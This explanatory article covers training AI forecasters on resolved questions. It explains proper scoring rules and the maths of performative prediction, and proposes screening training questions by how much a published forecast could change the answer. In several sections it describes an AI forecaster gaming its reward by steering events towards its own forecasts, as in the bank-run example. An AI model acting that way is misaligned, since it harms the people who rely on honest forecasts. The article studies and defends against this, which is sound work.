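# Forecasting questions that a published forecast can barely affect, and their use in training AI forecasters

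## How AI forecasters learn from outcomes, and why influence is a problem

An AI forecaster is a program, today usually a large language model, that estimates how likely future events are. Developers train these models by posing many questions about the future, waiting for the answers, and rewarding the forecasts that came closest. This works well when forecasts don't affect the outcome, but sometimes they do. For example, a widely read forecast that a bank will fail can lead depositors to withdraw their money, which may cause the bank to fail. A model rewarded for accuracy could therefore score well either by predicting events correctly or by pushing events towards its own forecasts.

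One proposed remedy is to train models on insulated questions, whose recorded answers would be almost the same whatever forecast anyone published. Examples are tomorrow's highest temperature in a city and an economic statistic for a month that has already ended. A model trained only on such questions would get little or no reward for steering events.

### The training loop

Training starts from a resolvable question, a question about the future with a stated date and a rule for settling the answer. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Will the highest temperature in Dallas be between 84-85°F on April 18?" The question also needs a resolution source, the instrument, dataset or publication whose record settles the answer. For Dallas, this could be the daily maximum that the US National Weather Service publishes for one named airport station. Without a named station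 the question is ambiguous, because thermometers a few miles apart can differ by more than one degree.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, the answer receives a score, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the score depends on what happened in the world. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*.

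1. They took 10,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and gave each one a random forecast date between its opening and its scheduled close.
2. A news search service supplied headlines from before that date, which went into the model's prompt as evidence.
3. The model, with 14 billion parameters, wrote out its reasoning and ended with one probability between 0 and 1.
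4. Polymarket's record supplied the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.
5. The reward was minus the squared gap between the probability and the outcome.
6. The model answered each question several times, and the algorithm adjusted its parameters so that the reasoning behind better-scoring answers became more likely.

The model met each question only once, in date order, because repeated passes let it memorise how events had turned out. A longer run with 100,000 added machine-written questions, together with combining seven answers per question, cut the average squared gap between forecast and outcome from 0.215 to 0.190 on 1,265 later questions. OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, scored 0.202. The market price was still well ahead at 0.151.

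### The Brier score, and why it rewards honesty

The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, and lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing.

Now suppose the forecaster really believes 70%. By reporting 70% it expects 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If it reports 90% to look decisive, it expects 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, and a timid 50% also costs 0.25. The same holds for any belief *q* and any report *p*, because the expected score works out as

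(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when the report equals the belief. The second term measures how uncertain the event is and does not depend on the report. The forecaster therefore does best in expectation by reporting its true belief, and a scoring rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

The guarantee applies to the score, though, and the update step can still undermine it. Turtel and colleagues found that a standard algorithm, GRPO, made the model overconfident because it rescales the rewards for each question, which shrinks the heavy penalty for a confident miss. With rescaling, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it.

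The guarantee also requires that the forecaster cannot influence the outcome, a condition the computer scientist John McCarthy stated in 1956. His paper dealt with a weather forecaster whose pay depends on the probabilities he announces and the weather that follows. In a later letter, McCarthy (1981) described the first problem as motivating the weatherman to report his actual subjective probabilities. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point out that the 1956 paper assumes neither the forecaster nor the person paying "can influence the predicted event". They call a target that meets this kind of condition forecast-invariant. The assumption is safe for weather, since forecasting rain doesn't cause rain, but less safe for economics. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative,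 Social Events*, traces the worry back to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that public economic forecasts can defeat themselves.

### What happens when a forecast moves the event

When the forecast affects the event, the forecaster can change the term q(1 − q), and so lower its expected score by making the event more predictable.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the response curve the paper assumes, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are self-consistent, meaning that publishing one of them makes the chance of a run equal to it. An honest forecaster would publish one of these. But a forecaster that only tries to get the best expected Brier score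 would publish 100%. That forecast produces a 94.6% chance of a run and an expected score of 0.054 (lower is better), while the honest forecast of 10% has an expected score of 0.09, and the bank would probably survive.

The bank example has a steep response curve, and most questions will have a much flatter one. The influence coefficient, *k*, measures the steepness as the change in an event's true probability per unit of change in the published forecast. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) derives the forecast with the best expected Brier score in a simple model where the event's probability moves part of the way towards the forecast. The figures below apply the paper's formula, with no penalty for misreporting, to an event that has a 70% chance if the forecaster reports 70%.

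| Influence coefficient *k* | Best-scoring forecast | Probability after publication | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 0.2100 |
| 0.05 | 71.1% | 70.1% | 0.2099 |
| 0.2 | 76.7% | 71.3% | 0.2073 |
| 0.4 | 100% | 82.0% | 0.1800 |

At an influence coefficient of 0.05, the distortion is about one percentage point and the gain is 0.0001. Training would probably not pick up so small a gain, because a single outcome can move the score between 0.09 and 0.49. At 0.4, the forecaster gives a probability of 100% to an event that still fails to happen nearly one time in five. So a training question's influence coefficient needs to be small, though not necessarily zero.

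The two examples are typical. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions on how events respond to forecasts, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches what the forecaster believes after publishing it.

A good track record also doesn't rule out steering. The newspaper's AI would forecast runs at 100%, and they would happen 94.6% of the time, which looks like excellent forecasting. Perdomo shows that forecasts that shape events can even be perfectly calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, and still account for none of the variation in what happens.

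### Retrospective and live training

Training can reward a model for steering an outcome only if the outcome happens after the forecast. In retrospective training, developers use questions that have already resolved and hide later information from the model, so its forecast cannot have caused the answer. In live training, the model forecasts events that are still open and is rewarded when they resolve, so its forecast can affect the answer if someone sees it.

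Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes how the forecasting company Mantic used Tinker, a model-training service, to train OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 resolved questions. Each question asked whether an event would occur before a given date, and all dated from August 2024 to December 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff. Mantic gathered research on each question beforehand and put it in the prompt. It used the Brier score as the reward because the logarithmic score, also proper, made training less stable. That may be because the Brier score cannot exceed 1, whereas the logarithmic penalty for a confident miss has no limit.

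The test used questions from a tournament on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. On its scale, answering 50% every time scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Training raised the model from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Without the research, training added 3 points instead of 7. The tournament took place in the second quarter of 2025, within the period the training questions cover, so some of the gain could come from later facts that the model absorbed in training. Turtel and colleagues avoided this by testing only on forecasts dated after the last training question had resolved.

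Such leaks are the persistent problem with retrospective training, and they get worse when the model can search the web, which already contains the answers. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let a model search while training on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions. They blocked prediction-market sites, dropped pages dated after the forecast date, and had a second model inspect the remaining pages. The gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies shrank from 0.185 to 0.128. On questions chosen because the market was unsure of them, the trained model's Brier score of 0.254 was slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, but worse than the 0.25 that a constant 50% forecast would have scored.

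Live training has no such leak, because nobody knows the answers yet. Each day FutureWorld, a live system, turns material from 72 websites into an average of 2,047 yes/no questions and keeps 500, chosen to balance subjects and remove near-duplicates. At 20:00 the model searches the web and forecasts events due to resolve the next day. At 20:30 the following evening the system looks up the answers, attaches a reward to each stored forecast and updates the model. About 36% of the questions have no answer available by then and are dropped, which leaves roughly 320 a day for training.

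Han and colleagues trained three small open models this way for eight days, then tested each day's version on the same 500 questions. Accuracy generally rose from day to day, and the Brier score and calibration error improved. They plot these gains without giving numbers, so the gains can't be compared directly with Mantic's 7 points. All three models also improved on a separate daily benchmark that included multiple-choice and numerical questions, and some beat GPT-5.4 with web search. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with Open Worlds*, have since built a larger live system, EvoForesight, which writes next-day questions from 125 websites. Its reinforcement learning improved the calibration of numerical forecasts far more than accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which rose by 1.3 points.

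None of these live systems was meant to influence events, and FutureWorld's design gives it some protection against doing so. It stores its forecasts until the answers arrive, and a forecast that nobody reads can't affect the outcome. Its training update also happens to help. The model makes four forecasts per question, all scored against the same outcome, and GRPO learns only from the differences between their rewards. If one forecast had shifted the event, the other three rewards would have changed too, so much of the credit for steering would cancel. This cancellation doesn't occur in an algorithm that compares each reward with a learned baseline, as Turtel and colleagues' most accurate one did.

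Storing forecasts prevents them from influencing outcomes only until someone wants to use them, and people want forecasts in order to act on them. When a model serves customers and keeps training on its own resolved forecasts, customers can act on those forecasts while training rewards the model for their accuracy. Developers are moving toward such systems. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) reports a retrospective run that cut the Brier score on 293 Metaculus questions from 0.247 to 0.179, and describes feedback loops during deployment as under active exploration.

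Existing question filters do not address this problem. FutureWorld removes questions that are trivial, unsafe to release, or impossible to settle from the public record, but it does not check whether a forecast could change the answer. The proposal under study adds that check by admitting only questions whose influence coefficient is close to zero. Other remedies change the scoring rule or hide the forecast, but this one leaves the Brier score and the training loop unchanged. It would keep the question about the Dallas temperature and exclude one about a bank run.

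## Testing whether a forecast can change the answer

The Dallas temperature and the bank run are easy cases. A developer who sorts thousands of questions needs one procedure that also works for the many harder ones, such as next month's inflation rate, the number of flu admissions in a city or the price of Bitcoin at noon.

### Three routes to the recorded answer

There are three ways to check for in which a forecast can change a question's recorded answer. It can affect the event itself, how a person or an instrument measures the event, or the figure an organisation publishes to settle the question.

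In the event route, a forecast changes the event itself by changing what people do, as when depositors withdraw their money because they expect a bank run. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two hospital examples. A forecast that a patient will probably die can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. A forecast that a discharged patient will probably return soon can instead lead the hospital to arrange follow-up care that prevents the return.

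On the measurement route, the record of the event changes but the event doesn't. Someone might warm the thermometer, as people suspect happened to a weather sensor in Paris. On the publication route, whoever compiles or releases the figure might delay it, round it differently or revise it. A delay alone can change the answer if the question has a deadline.

Fybish and Susnjak write that predictions influence outcomes whenever they concern people. That rule is too broad for screening questions. Last month's unemployment rate concerns people, but nobody can go back and find a job last month. A more useful screen looks at each route separately:

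1. Write down what will settle the question: the figure, the organisation that publishes it, and the moment at which it becomes final.
2. For each route, list who could change the figure. Include the forecasting model itself if it can send messages or place orders.
3. Estimate how long each person or group would need to act, and compare that with the time left after the forecast appears.
4. Work out what they would gain. Some people profit from the answer itself, for example because they have bet on it. Others, like the depositors, are protecting themselves and change the answer as a side effect.
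5. Estimate the influence coefficient *k*. For each person or group, multiply the change in their chance of acting when the forecast goes from 0% to 100% by the effect of their action on the answer. Add up the results.
6. Reject the question if the total is too large, or if there is no sensible way to estimate it.

For example, suppose raising a temperature forecast from 0% to 100% increases the chance of tampering by 1 in 10,000, and tampering always flips the answer. Then *k* is 0.0001. If raising a bank-run forecast from 0% to 100% makes a run 50 percentage points more likely, *k* is 0.5.

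Step 5 multiplies two numbers, so a question can pass if either is close to zero. For instance, judges have complete control over their ruling, but most would ignore a forecast of it. That protection is weaker than when nobody can physically change the outcome, because it depends on a guess about the judges' motives.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US prediction markets, already applies a similar test. In a 2026 Federal Register notice, it restates the rule that exchanges may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". According to Mondaq's *CFTC Issues Guidance and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, CFTC staff single out contracts that settle based on the actions of one person or a small group, such as a referee's decisions.

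The legal test is aimed at deliberate manipulation, so it is narrower than the test a training set needs. A question about a bank run might pass the legal test because no single depositor controls the outcome, but it would fail the forecasting screen because thousands of depositors can react to the same forecast. A listing also doesn't prove that anyone outside the exchange examined the contract closely. An exchange can certify its own contract and notify the CFTC one business day before trading starts. Exchanges certified about 1,600 event contracts in 2025, compared with about five a year from 2006 to 2020. Developers who take questions from a prediction market should therefore run their own screen.

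### The formal condition

Boeken and colleagues state the condition using the notation P(Y | do(F)), where Y is the answer and F is the forecast. The "do" means someone sets the forecast to a particular value and leaves everything else to run as it would have.

P(Y | do(F)), the probability of the answer when someone sets the published forecast to F, differs from P(Y | F), the probability of the answer when the forecaster gives F. When a good forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain, it rains about 90% of the time, so P(Y | F) changes with F. But if someone replaced a published 10% with 90%, rain would be no more likely. P(Y | do(F)) is therefore the same for every F, and a target with this property is called forecast-invariant.

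A causal graph helps check the condition. It has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. In the graph for a forecasting question, arrows run from the event to the measurement, then to the published figure, then to the recorded answer. Each of the three routes is a path from the forecast into one of these stages, usually through people who read the forecast. If no chain of arrows leads from the forecast to the recorded answer, the target is forecast-invariant.

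Boeken and colleagues use a more general condition, d-separation, which also covers conditional questions such as "If the city closes its schools, will flu admissions exceed 500?" The forecast might affect admissions by persuading the city to close schools. Conditioning on the closure blocks that path, so d-separation holds if the forecast has no other way to affect admissions and no hidden factor influences both closures and admissions. Boeken and colleagues prove that when only the graph is known, d-separation is necessary and sufficient to guarantee forecast-invariance.

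When a published forecast can change the outcome, a correct forecast may not exist. In a simplified Covid-19 example, policymakers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many cases exceeds 50%, and distancing always keeps cases low. A forecast above 50% is then wrong because few cases follow. A lower forecast is also wrong, because policymakers don't impose distancing and many cases follow.

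Making a question conditional may not rescue it if it fails the screen, because the forecaster can gain by steering which condition comes about, as Hudson (2024) explains in *Joint Scoring Rules*. Suppose a hospital will choose whichever of two treatments has the higher forecast success rate, and the true rates are 50% and 25%. If the forecaster reports both rates honestly, the hospital chooses the better treatment and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster instead gives the better treatment 20% and the other an honest 25%, the hospital chooses the worse treatment and the expected score improves to 0.19. The false 20% is never scored because the hospital doesn't use that treatment. A conditional question therefore passes only if the forecast also can't affect whether the condition comes about.

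Forecast-invariance is all or nothing, and few real questions satisfy it exactly. For example, someone could respond to a temperature forecast by using a heater to change the reading at the weather station. Boeken and colleagues accept that the assumption may be hard to justify in practice. The graph is useful for finding the routes by which a forecast could affect the answer, and the influence coefficient measures how strong their effect is.

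### How small is small enough

Let *q* be the forecast that is accurate if published, so that publishing *q* makes the event happen with probability *q*. Suppose that publishing a forecast *f* makes the true probability q + k(f − q), where *k* measures the forecast's influence. The real response won't be exactly linear, but a straight line is a fair approximation when influence is small.

Write *d* = f − q for the distance between the published forecast and *q*. The forecast is q + d, the true probability is q + kd, and the gap between them is (1 − k)d. The expected Brier score is the squared gap plus the event's own uncertainty:

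(1 − k)²d² + (q + kd)(1 − q − kd).

The second part multiplies out to q(1 − q) + k(1 − 2q)d − k²d². Since (1 − k)² − k² = 1 − 2k, the whole expression becomes

q(1 − q) + k(1 − 2q)d + (1 − 2k)d².

The first term is the score for reporting *q* honestly. The middle term is the effect of steering, which lowers the score when the forecast moves from *q* towards whichever of 0% and 100% is nearer. The last term is the net loss in score from reporting a forecast other than *q*.

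If *k* is below 1/2, the expression traces a U-shaped curve in *d*. Its lowest point is where the slope, k(1 − 2q) + 2(1 − 2k)d, equals zero:

d* = −k(1 − 2q) / (2(1 − 2k)).

Putting d* back into the expression gives the gain over reporting *q*:

k²(1 − 2q)² / (4(1 − 2k)).

For an event with *q* = 0.3, an honest report scores 0.21. With *k* = 0.01, the best-scoring report is 0.298 and the gain is about 0.000004. With *k* = 0.2, the best-scoring report is 0.233 and the gain is about 0.0027. The gain grows a little faster than the square of *k*, so making *k* 20 times larger makes the gain about 650 times larger.

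The same formulas work when *k* is negative, as with the hospital that prevents readmissions. At *k* = −0.2 the best-scoring report is 0.329, because overstating the risk lowers the actual risk. The gain is 0.0011, which is smaller than for *k* = 0.2 but still rewards a forecaster for steering the outcome.

As *k* nears 1/2, the penalty term (1 − 2k)d² shrinks towards zero and the best-scoring report moves to 0% or 100%. It can reach 0% at much smaller values of *k*, such as 0.375 for an event with *q* = 0.3 and about 0.09 for one with *q* = 0.05. Above 1/2 the curve turns upside down, so an extreme forecast scores best even for an event with a 50% chance.

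Oesterheld and colleagues study the same straight-line model and give a bound on the error, which implies that the best-scoring report on a yes/no question misses the true probability by at most *k*/2. In their simulations, some events reach this limit for every *k* up to 1/2. Above 1/2, the error shrinks while the steering gets worse. At *k* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.3, the forecaster reports 0% and the true probability falls to 3%, so the forecast is only three points off even though it has prevented most of the events it was supposed to predict.

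A developer could instead look for a scoring rule that keeps the best-scoring report close to the truth. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such rules exist for yes/no questions, but that they make accuracy vastly more important at some probabilities than at others. For questions with three or more answers, such as which of five bands a temperature will fall in, no proper scoring rule can make the gap between the best-scoring report and the truth arbitrarily small. Screening helps with both kinds of question.

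Training may not pick up the gain, because chance outcomes make an average score noisy. The last column of this table gives the number of independent questions needed for the standard error, which measures that noise, to equal the gain.

| *k* | Best-scoring report, *q* = 30% | Gain over reporting *q* | Largest error for any event | Questions before the gain stands out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29.8% | 0.000004 | 0.5 points | 2 billion |
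| 0.05 | 28.9% | 0.0001 | 2.5 points | 2.7 million |
| 0.2 | 23.3% | 0.0027 | 10 points | 4,700 |

At FutureWorld's rate of 320 questions a day, a live training system would take about 15 days to reach 4,700 questions and about 23 years to reach 2.7 million.

Small gains could still add up faster than the table implies. The calculation assumes that forecasts influence every question equally, but a real set will contain a few questions that are much easier to influence. One question with *k* = 0.2 offers as much reward for steering as about 650 questions with *k* = 0.01, so a low average can hide most of the reward. Questions can also share a cause. A forecast that moves the oil price might shift the answers to dozens of questions about fuel, shipping and inflation, and the forecaster would then gain on all of them at once.

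A model may also be able to steer outcomes without learning to do so from noisy scores. Hudson points out that it could search among possible forecasts and choose the one with the best expected score, which would include any gain from the forecast's influence on the outcome. Training many models and keeping the ones that score best could have a similar effect.

A ceiling of *k* = 0.05 for any single question seems reasonable, as long as most questions are far below it. The error is then at most 2.5 points, and the gain at most *k*²/4, or about 0.0006. But developers will usually be guessing at *k* and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so they should accept a question only when they can explain why each route is closed or nearly closed.

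### Audience and time

A question's *k* can depend on who reads the forecast. A forecast of a shop's sales may well change those sales if the manager uses it to order stock, but not if only a supplier's accountant sees it. A developer should assume a wide audience when screening questions, even if the training system keeps its forecasts private.

Time matters too, because most actions take a while to have an effect. Nobody can change tomorrow's temperature in response to a forecast, but Fybish and Susnjak note that climate forecasts can inform policies that may change the environment. A question about the average temperature in 2100 is therefore less insulated than one about tomorrow's. Boeken and colleagues mention a Covid-19 forecasting study in Germany and Poland that kept to short horizons because new public health measures would have little effect on cases so soon.

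A shorter horizon makes a question harder to influence when the only available actions are slow, like passing a law or vaccinating a population. It can make the question easier to influence when someone can act in seconds, because a small push just before the deadline has less time to wear off. Bitcoin prices are a well-documented example.

### Three questions through the screen

The question "Will the highest temperature in Dallas be between 84-85°F on April 18?" passes the test when asked the day before. Nobody can warm a city in a day, though people can cause some other natural events, such as wildfires. Changing the measurement is slightly more feasible, because the band is narrow and a small disturbance at the thermometer could change the answer. But a person would need to reach the right instrument on the right day, and would gain little without a large bet on the result. A weather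 service employee could alter the published figure, but would risk their job for the same small gain. These obstacles suggest a *k* far below 0.01.

The question "Will Bitcoin's price be higher at 12:05 than at 12:00?" fails this test. Polymarket launched a contract on this kind of question in February 2026. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) found that net order flow on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, then rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds before each deadline. The jump was 3.9 times as large when the contract was close to even just before the deadline as it was otherwise. In those cases, about a quarter of the price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas a move caused by real news would have lasted.

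Dai and colleagues then examined the 10% of five-minute windows with the most unusual last-second trading. A side that the market gave a 90-100% chance just before the deadline normally lost 1% of the time, but it lost 34% of the time when a late push went against it. They identified 821 accounts, out of about 243,000, that made $8.2 million in these windows over two months. Some of that total may be luck, because they chose the accounts partly for having profited, but this doesn't affect the trading pattern.

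The signs of manipulation depended heavily on the details of the question. A similar contract with a fifteen-minute window showed only a 7% rise in last-second trading and no detectable effect on the price. In August 2026 Polymarket began settling the five-minute contract on the average price over the last 60 seconds. A ten-second push then moved the settlement price only a sixth as much, and the signs of manipulation largely disappeared.

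These traders were acting on bets, and Dai and colleagues did not test whether a published forecast changes what traders do. The study shows that a few people can move the answer in seconds, but not how often a forecast would prompt them to. That frequency is hard to estimate, and a forecast could plausibly affect it by moving the odds, which changes which side is cheapest to push. Averaging the price makes a last-second push much less effective, but a widely followed forecast could still lead people to buy or sell Bitcoin earlier in the window. A question that uses the averaged price might be acceptable for a model with few readers, but not for one with millions.

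The question "Will the president say the word 'recession' in tomorrow's speech?" fails this test. One person decides the answer, can do so in a second, and might want to prove a forecast wrong. In September 2026 the CFTC warned exchanges that bets on whether someone will say certain words, meet someone or attend an event carry heightened manipulation risks, which exchanges must address before listing them (Law360, *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*). Because a forecast could so easily change what the president says, a developer can reject the question without looking at who writes the transcript.

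## Weather, earthquakes and the sky

The Dallas question passed the screen because nobody can change a city's weather overnight. The same reasoning applies to most weather, earthquakes, eruptions and events in the sky, and public agencies record nearly all of them. But some outcomes are so predictable, or so random, that a model learns little from forecasting them, and people can change a few of the events.

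Predictability here means beating the base rate, which is how often the event has happened in similar periods in the past.

| Category | Usual resolution source | Typical question | How far ahead forecasters beat the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | National weather service record for one station | Will Dallas reach 90°F on Friday? | A week to ten days |
| Thunderstorm rain | The same | Will more than half an inch fall at the station tomorrow? | One or two days |
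| Hurricane season | US National Hurricane Center | Will the Atlantic have more than seven hurricanes this year? | Months, but only slightly |
| Large earthquakes | US Geological Survey catalogue | Will a magnitude 7 earthquake strike in the next 30 days? | Hardly at all |
| Eruptions | Volcano observatories and the Smithsonian's Global Volcanism Program | Will Kīlauea erupt before March 1? | Days to weeks, at closely watched volcanoes |
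| Solar flares | US weather satellites | Will the Sun produce an X-class flare this week? | A few days |
| Eclipses | Astronomical calculation | Will the Moon cover the Sun over Luxor on August 2, 2027? | Centuries |

### Weather

The base rate for a temperature question comes from the weather station's history. If the high has passed 85°F on 30% of past April 18ths, a forecaster with no other information should answer 30%. Weather models do much better than the base rate for the next few days, but their advantage shrinks with each extra day and is almost gone after two weeks.

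The advantage shrinks because every model starts from a slightly wrong estimate of today's atmosphere, and the errors grow. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the two-week limit to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, in whose early model errors doubled about every five days. At that pace, an error one-eighth the size of the weather's normal variation grows as large as the variation itself after three doublings, or about 15 days. The forecast is then no better than a guess from the station's history.

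By the same arithmetic, cutting the initial errors to a tenth of their size should add more than 16 days of useful forecasts. The real gain is smaller because small errors grow faster than large ones. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2019 estimate that even this improvement would extend skillful forecasts in the mid-latitudes to only about 15 days ahead.

Their own experiment suggests that limit may be less firm. For 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, until its forecast matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. The adjusted forecasts had 86% less error at ten days, and in a smaller set tuned over longer periods, some skill lasted to about 33 days. The method can't yet be used for real forecasts because it requires knowing the later weather. Part of the gain also came from cancelling GraphCast's mistakes,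 since the same starting conditions cut the error of a second model, Pangu-Weather, by only 21% at best. For now, a developer can treat temperature questions more than two weeks ahead as questions about base rates.

The two-week figure applies to large pressure patterns several kilometres up, and many of the things people ask about are harder to predict. According to *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (2024), forecasters can predict rain from thunderstorms and similar small systems only one or two days ahead. In summer, when thunderstorms bring much of the rain, a forecaster asked whether one station will get half an inch next Thursday therefore has to rely mostly on the base rate.

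The wording of a question also affects how much a model can learn from it. Suppose a forecast for Dallas is centred on the 84-85°F band and its errors follow a bell curve. The high lands in that band 38% of the time if the typical error (standard deviation) is 2°F, 26% if it is 3°F, and 13% if it is 6°F. More than a few days ahead, the high is therefore unlikely to land in any given two-degree band, whatever the forecaster knows. A threshold question, such as whether the high will pass 85°F, can stay near even odds at any lead time if the developer picks the threshold from the station's history.

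Storm counts are weakly predictable months ahead because the ocean changes much more slowly than the air. Warm Atlantic water favours hurricanes, and El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, tends to suppress them by strengthening the winds that tear Atlantic storms apart. The average Atlantic season has about 14 named storms and seven hurricanes. Counts of named storms depend partly on judgement, because forecasters at the National Hurricane Center decide whether a weak system qualifies for a name. Hurricane counts depend on judgement less, because a hurricane must reach a much higher wind speed. Tornado ratings depend on it more, because the US National Weather Service estimates a tornado's strength from the damage it leaves.

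Prediction markets tend to cover rarer events. Pietruska's *Catastrophe markets* lists bets on whether a Category 5 hurricane will hit the United States before 2027, whether a "megaquake" will strike by June 30 and whether 2026 will be the hottest year ever. Only four Category 5 hurricanes struck the US mainland between 1900 and 2025, so a forecaster who put the chance at 3% every year would be nearly right. A model would need decades of outcomes to learn to forecast more precisely.

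Answers can also come from reanalyses, in which weather agencies combine past observations with a weather model to estimate conditions everywhere on a grid. *Zephyrus* (Varambally, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) used a reanalysis called ERA5 to write weather questions from templates with blanks for the place, variable and period, and code computed each answer from the data. The same method could settle forecasting questions about places without a station, provided the question names the dataset and the grid point.

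### Earthquakes

The US Geological Survey says on its website that no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake, and that it doesn't expect anyone to do so in the foreseeable future. Seismologists can, however, estimate how often earthquakes of a given size happen. Earthquakes are useful for training AI forecasters because the right answer is a probability that anyone can calculate from these rates, and nobody can change the outcome.

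Earthquake questions are usually resolved using the USGS online catalogue. Each entry in the USGS feed *Magnitude 4.5+ Earthquakes, Past Week* (2026) gives a magnitude, the time of the last update and whether a person has reviewed it. USGS can revise a magnitude, so a question with a threshold of 7.0 should specify when the catalogue will be checked to resolve it.

#### The chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake in 30 days

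If earthquakes strike at random with a constant average rate, the number in any period follows a Poisson distribution. Let *α* be the average number expected in the period, and cut the period into *n* short slices. Each slice has a chance of about α/n of containing an earthquake, so the chance that all of them are empty is (1 − α/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−α) as the slices get shorter. The chance of at least one earthquake is then

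1 − exp(−α).

At an average of 15 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more a year, the expected number in 30 days, *α*, is 15 × 30/365 = 1.23, and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−1.23), or about 71%.

The rate of 15 a year fits recent decades well. The yearly counts in USGS's *Lists, Maps, and Statistics* total 330 for 2000–2021, which is exactly 15 a year. USGS's *Why are we having so many (or so few) earthquakes?* gives a long-term figure of about 16. An older USGS list, *Number of Magnitude 7.0 and Greater Earthquakes per Year*, averages 19.4 for 1900–2005, with a warning that the numbers would change as seismologists re-estimated old magnitudes.

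| Rate used | Earthquakes of magnitude 7+ per year | Chance of at least one in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| USGS counts, 2000–2021 | 15.0 | 71% |
| USGS long-term average | 16 | 73% |
| Older USGS list, 1900–2005 | 19.4 | 80% |

A model that learned the older rate would forecast nine percentage points too high. This would worsen its Brier score by an average of 0.09², or about 0.008, which is small but several times larger than the reward for steering at an influence coefficient of 0.2.

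#### How clustering changes the answer

The calculation assumes that earthquakes are independent, but large earthquakes set off others nearby. On June 24, 2026, earthquakes of magnitude 7.5 and 7.2 struck Venezuela. They add two to the yearly count, but either one is enough to resolve a 30-day question that includes that day as "yes". For a given yearly total, clustering therefore leaves more 30-day periods without an earthquake, which lowers the chance of a "yes".

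The figures in *Are megaquakes clustered?* (Daub, Ben-Naim and colleagues, 2012) put limits on the effect of clustering. Daub and colleagues counted 1,761 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more from 1900 to 2011, or 15.7 a year. Removing those that fell close in time and distance to a larger one left 1,253, or 11.2 a year, and the monthly counts of these fitted a Poisson distribution. They alone give a 60% chance of at least one earthquake in 30 days, and the removed earthquakes can only raise it. If all 1,761 had been independent, the chance would have been 73%. The true average lies between the two, and 60% is probably too low because Daub and colleagues deliberately removed too many earthquakes rather than too few.

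A developer who wants a single number can use the negative binomial distribution, which allows for bunching. *Earthquake Number Forecasts Testing* (2016) found that it fitted counts of magnitude 5 and larger earthquakes better than the Poisson distribution did. If the variance of the counts is *V* times their average, the chance of at least one earthquake becomes

1 − V^(−α/(V − 1)).

With an average of 15 earthquakes a year, the chance of at least one in 30 days falls from 71% to 67% if *V* is 1.2, and to 63% if *V* is 1.5.

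A forecaster can also learn how earthquakes cluster. The chance of a large earthquake is higher in the weeks after a very large one, while its aftershocks continue, and lower in quiet periods. According to *Random variability explains apparent global clustering of large earthquakes* (2011), the risk rises only within these local aftershock sequences, so a great earthquake in Chile doesn't make one in Japan more likely.

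People easily see larger patterns in earthquakes that occur at random. Shearer and Stark (2012), in *Global risk of big earthquakes has not recently increased*, generated 1,000 random earthquake lists and searched each one for its most surprising cluster. In 74% of the lists, that cluster appeared to have less than a 5% chance of occurring. A model that treats several great earthquakes in a few years as a trend will make the same mistake, and training on many resolved questions should correct it.

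#### Choosing the magnitude and the period

The Gutenberg-Richter law describes how the number of earthquakes falls as magnitude rises:

log₁₀ N = a − bM,

where *N* is the number of earthquakes of magnitude *M* or more, *a* depends on the region and period, and *b* is usually close to 1. With *b* = 1, each extra unit of magnitude makes earthquakes ten times rarer. The USGS counts for 2000–2021 follow this closely. The last column uses the Poisson formula to find the period in which at least one earthquake has an even chance.

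| Magnitude | Average per year | Period with a 50% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 1,766 | 3.4 hours |
| 6 or more | 152 | 40 hours |
| 7 or more | 15.0 | 17 days |
| 8 or more | 1.2 | 206 days |

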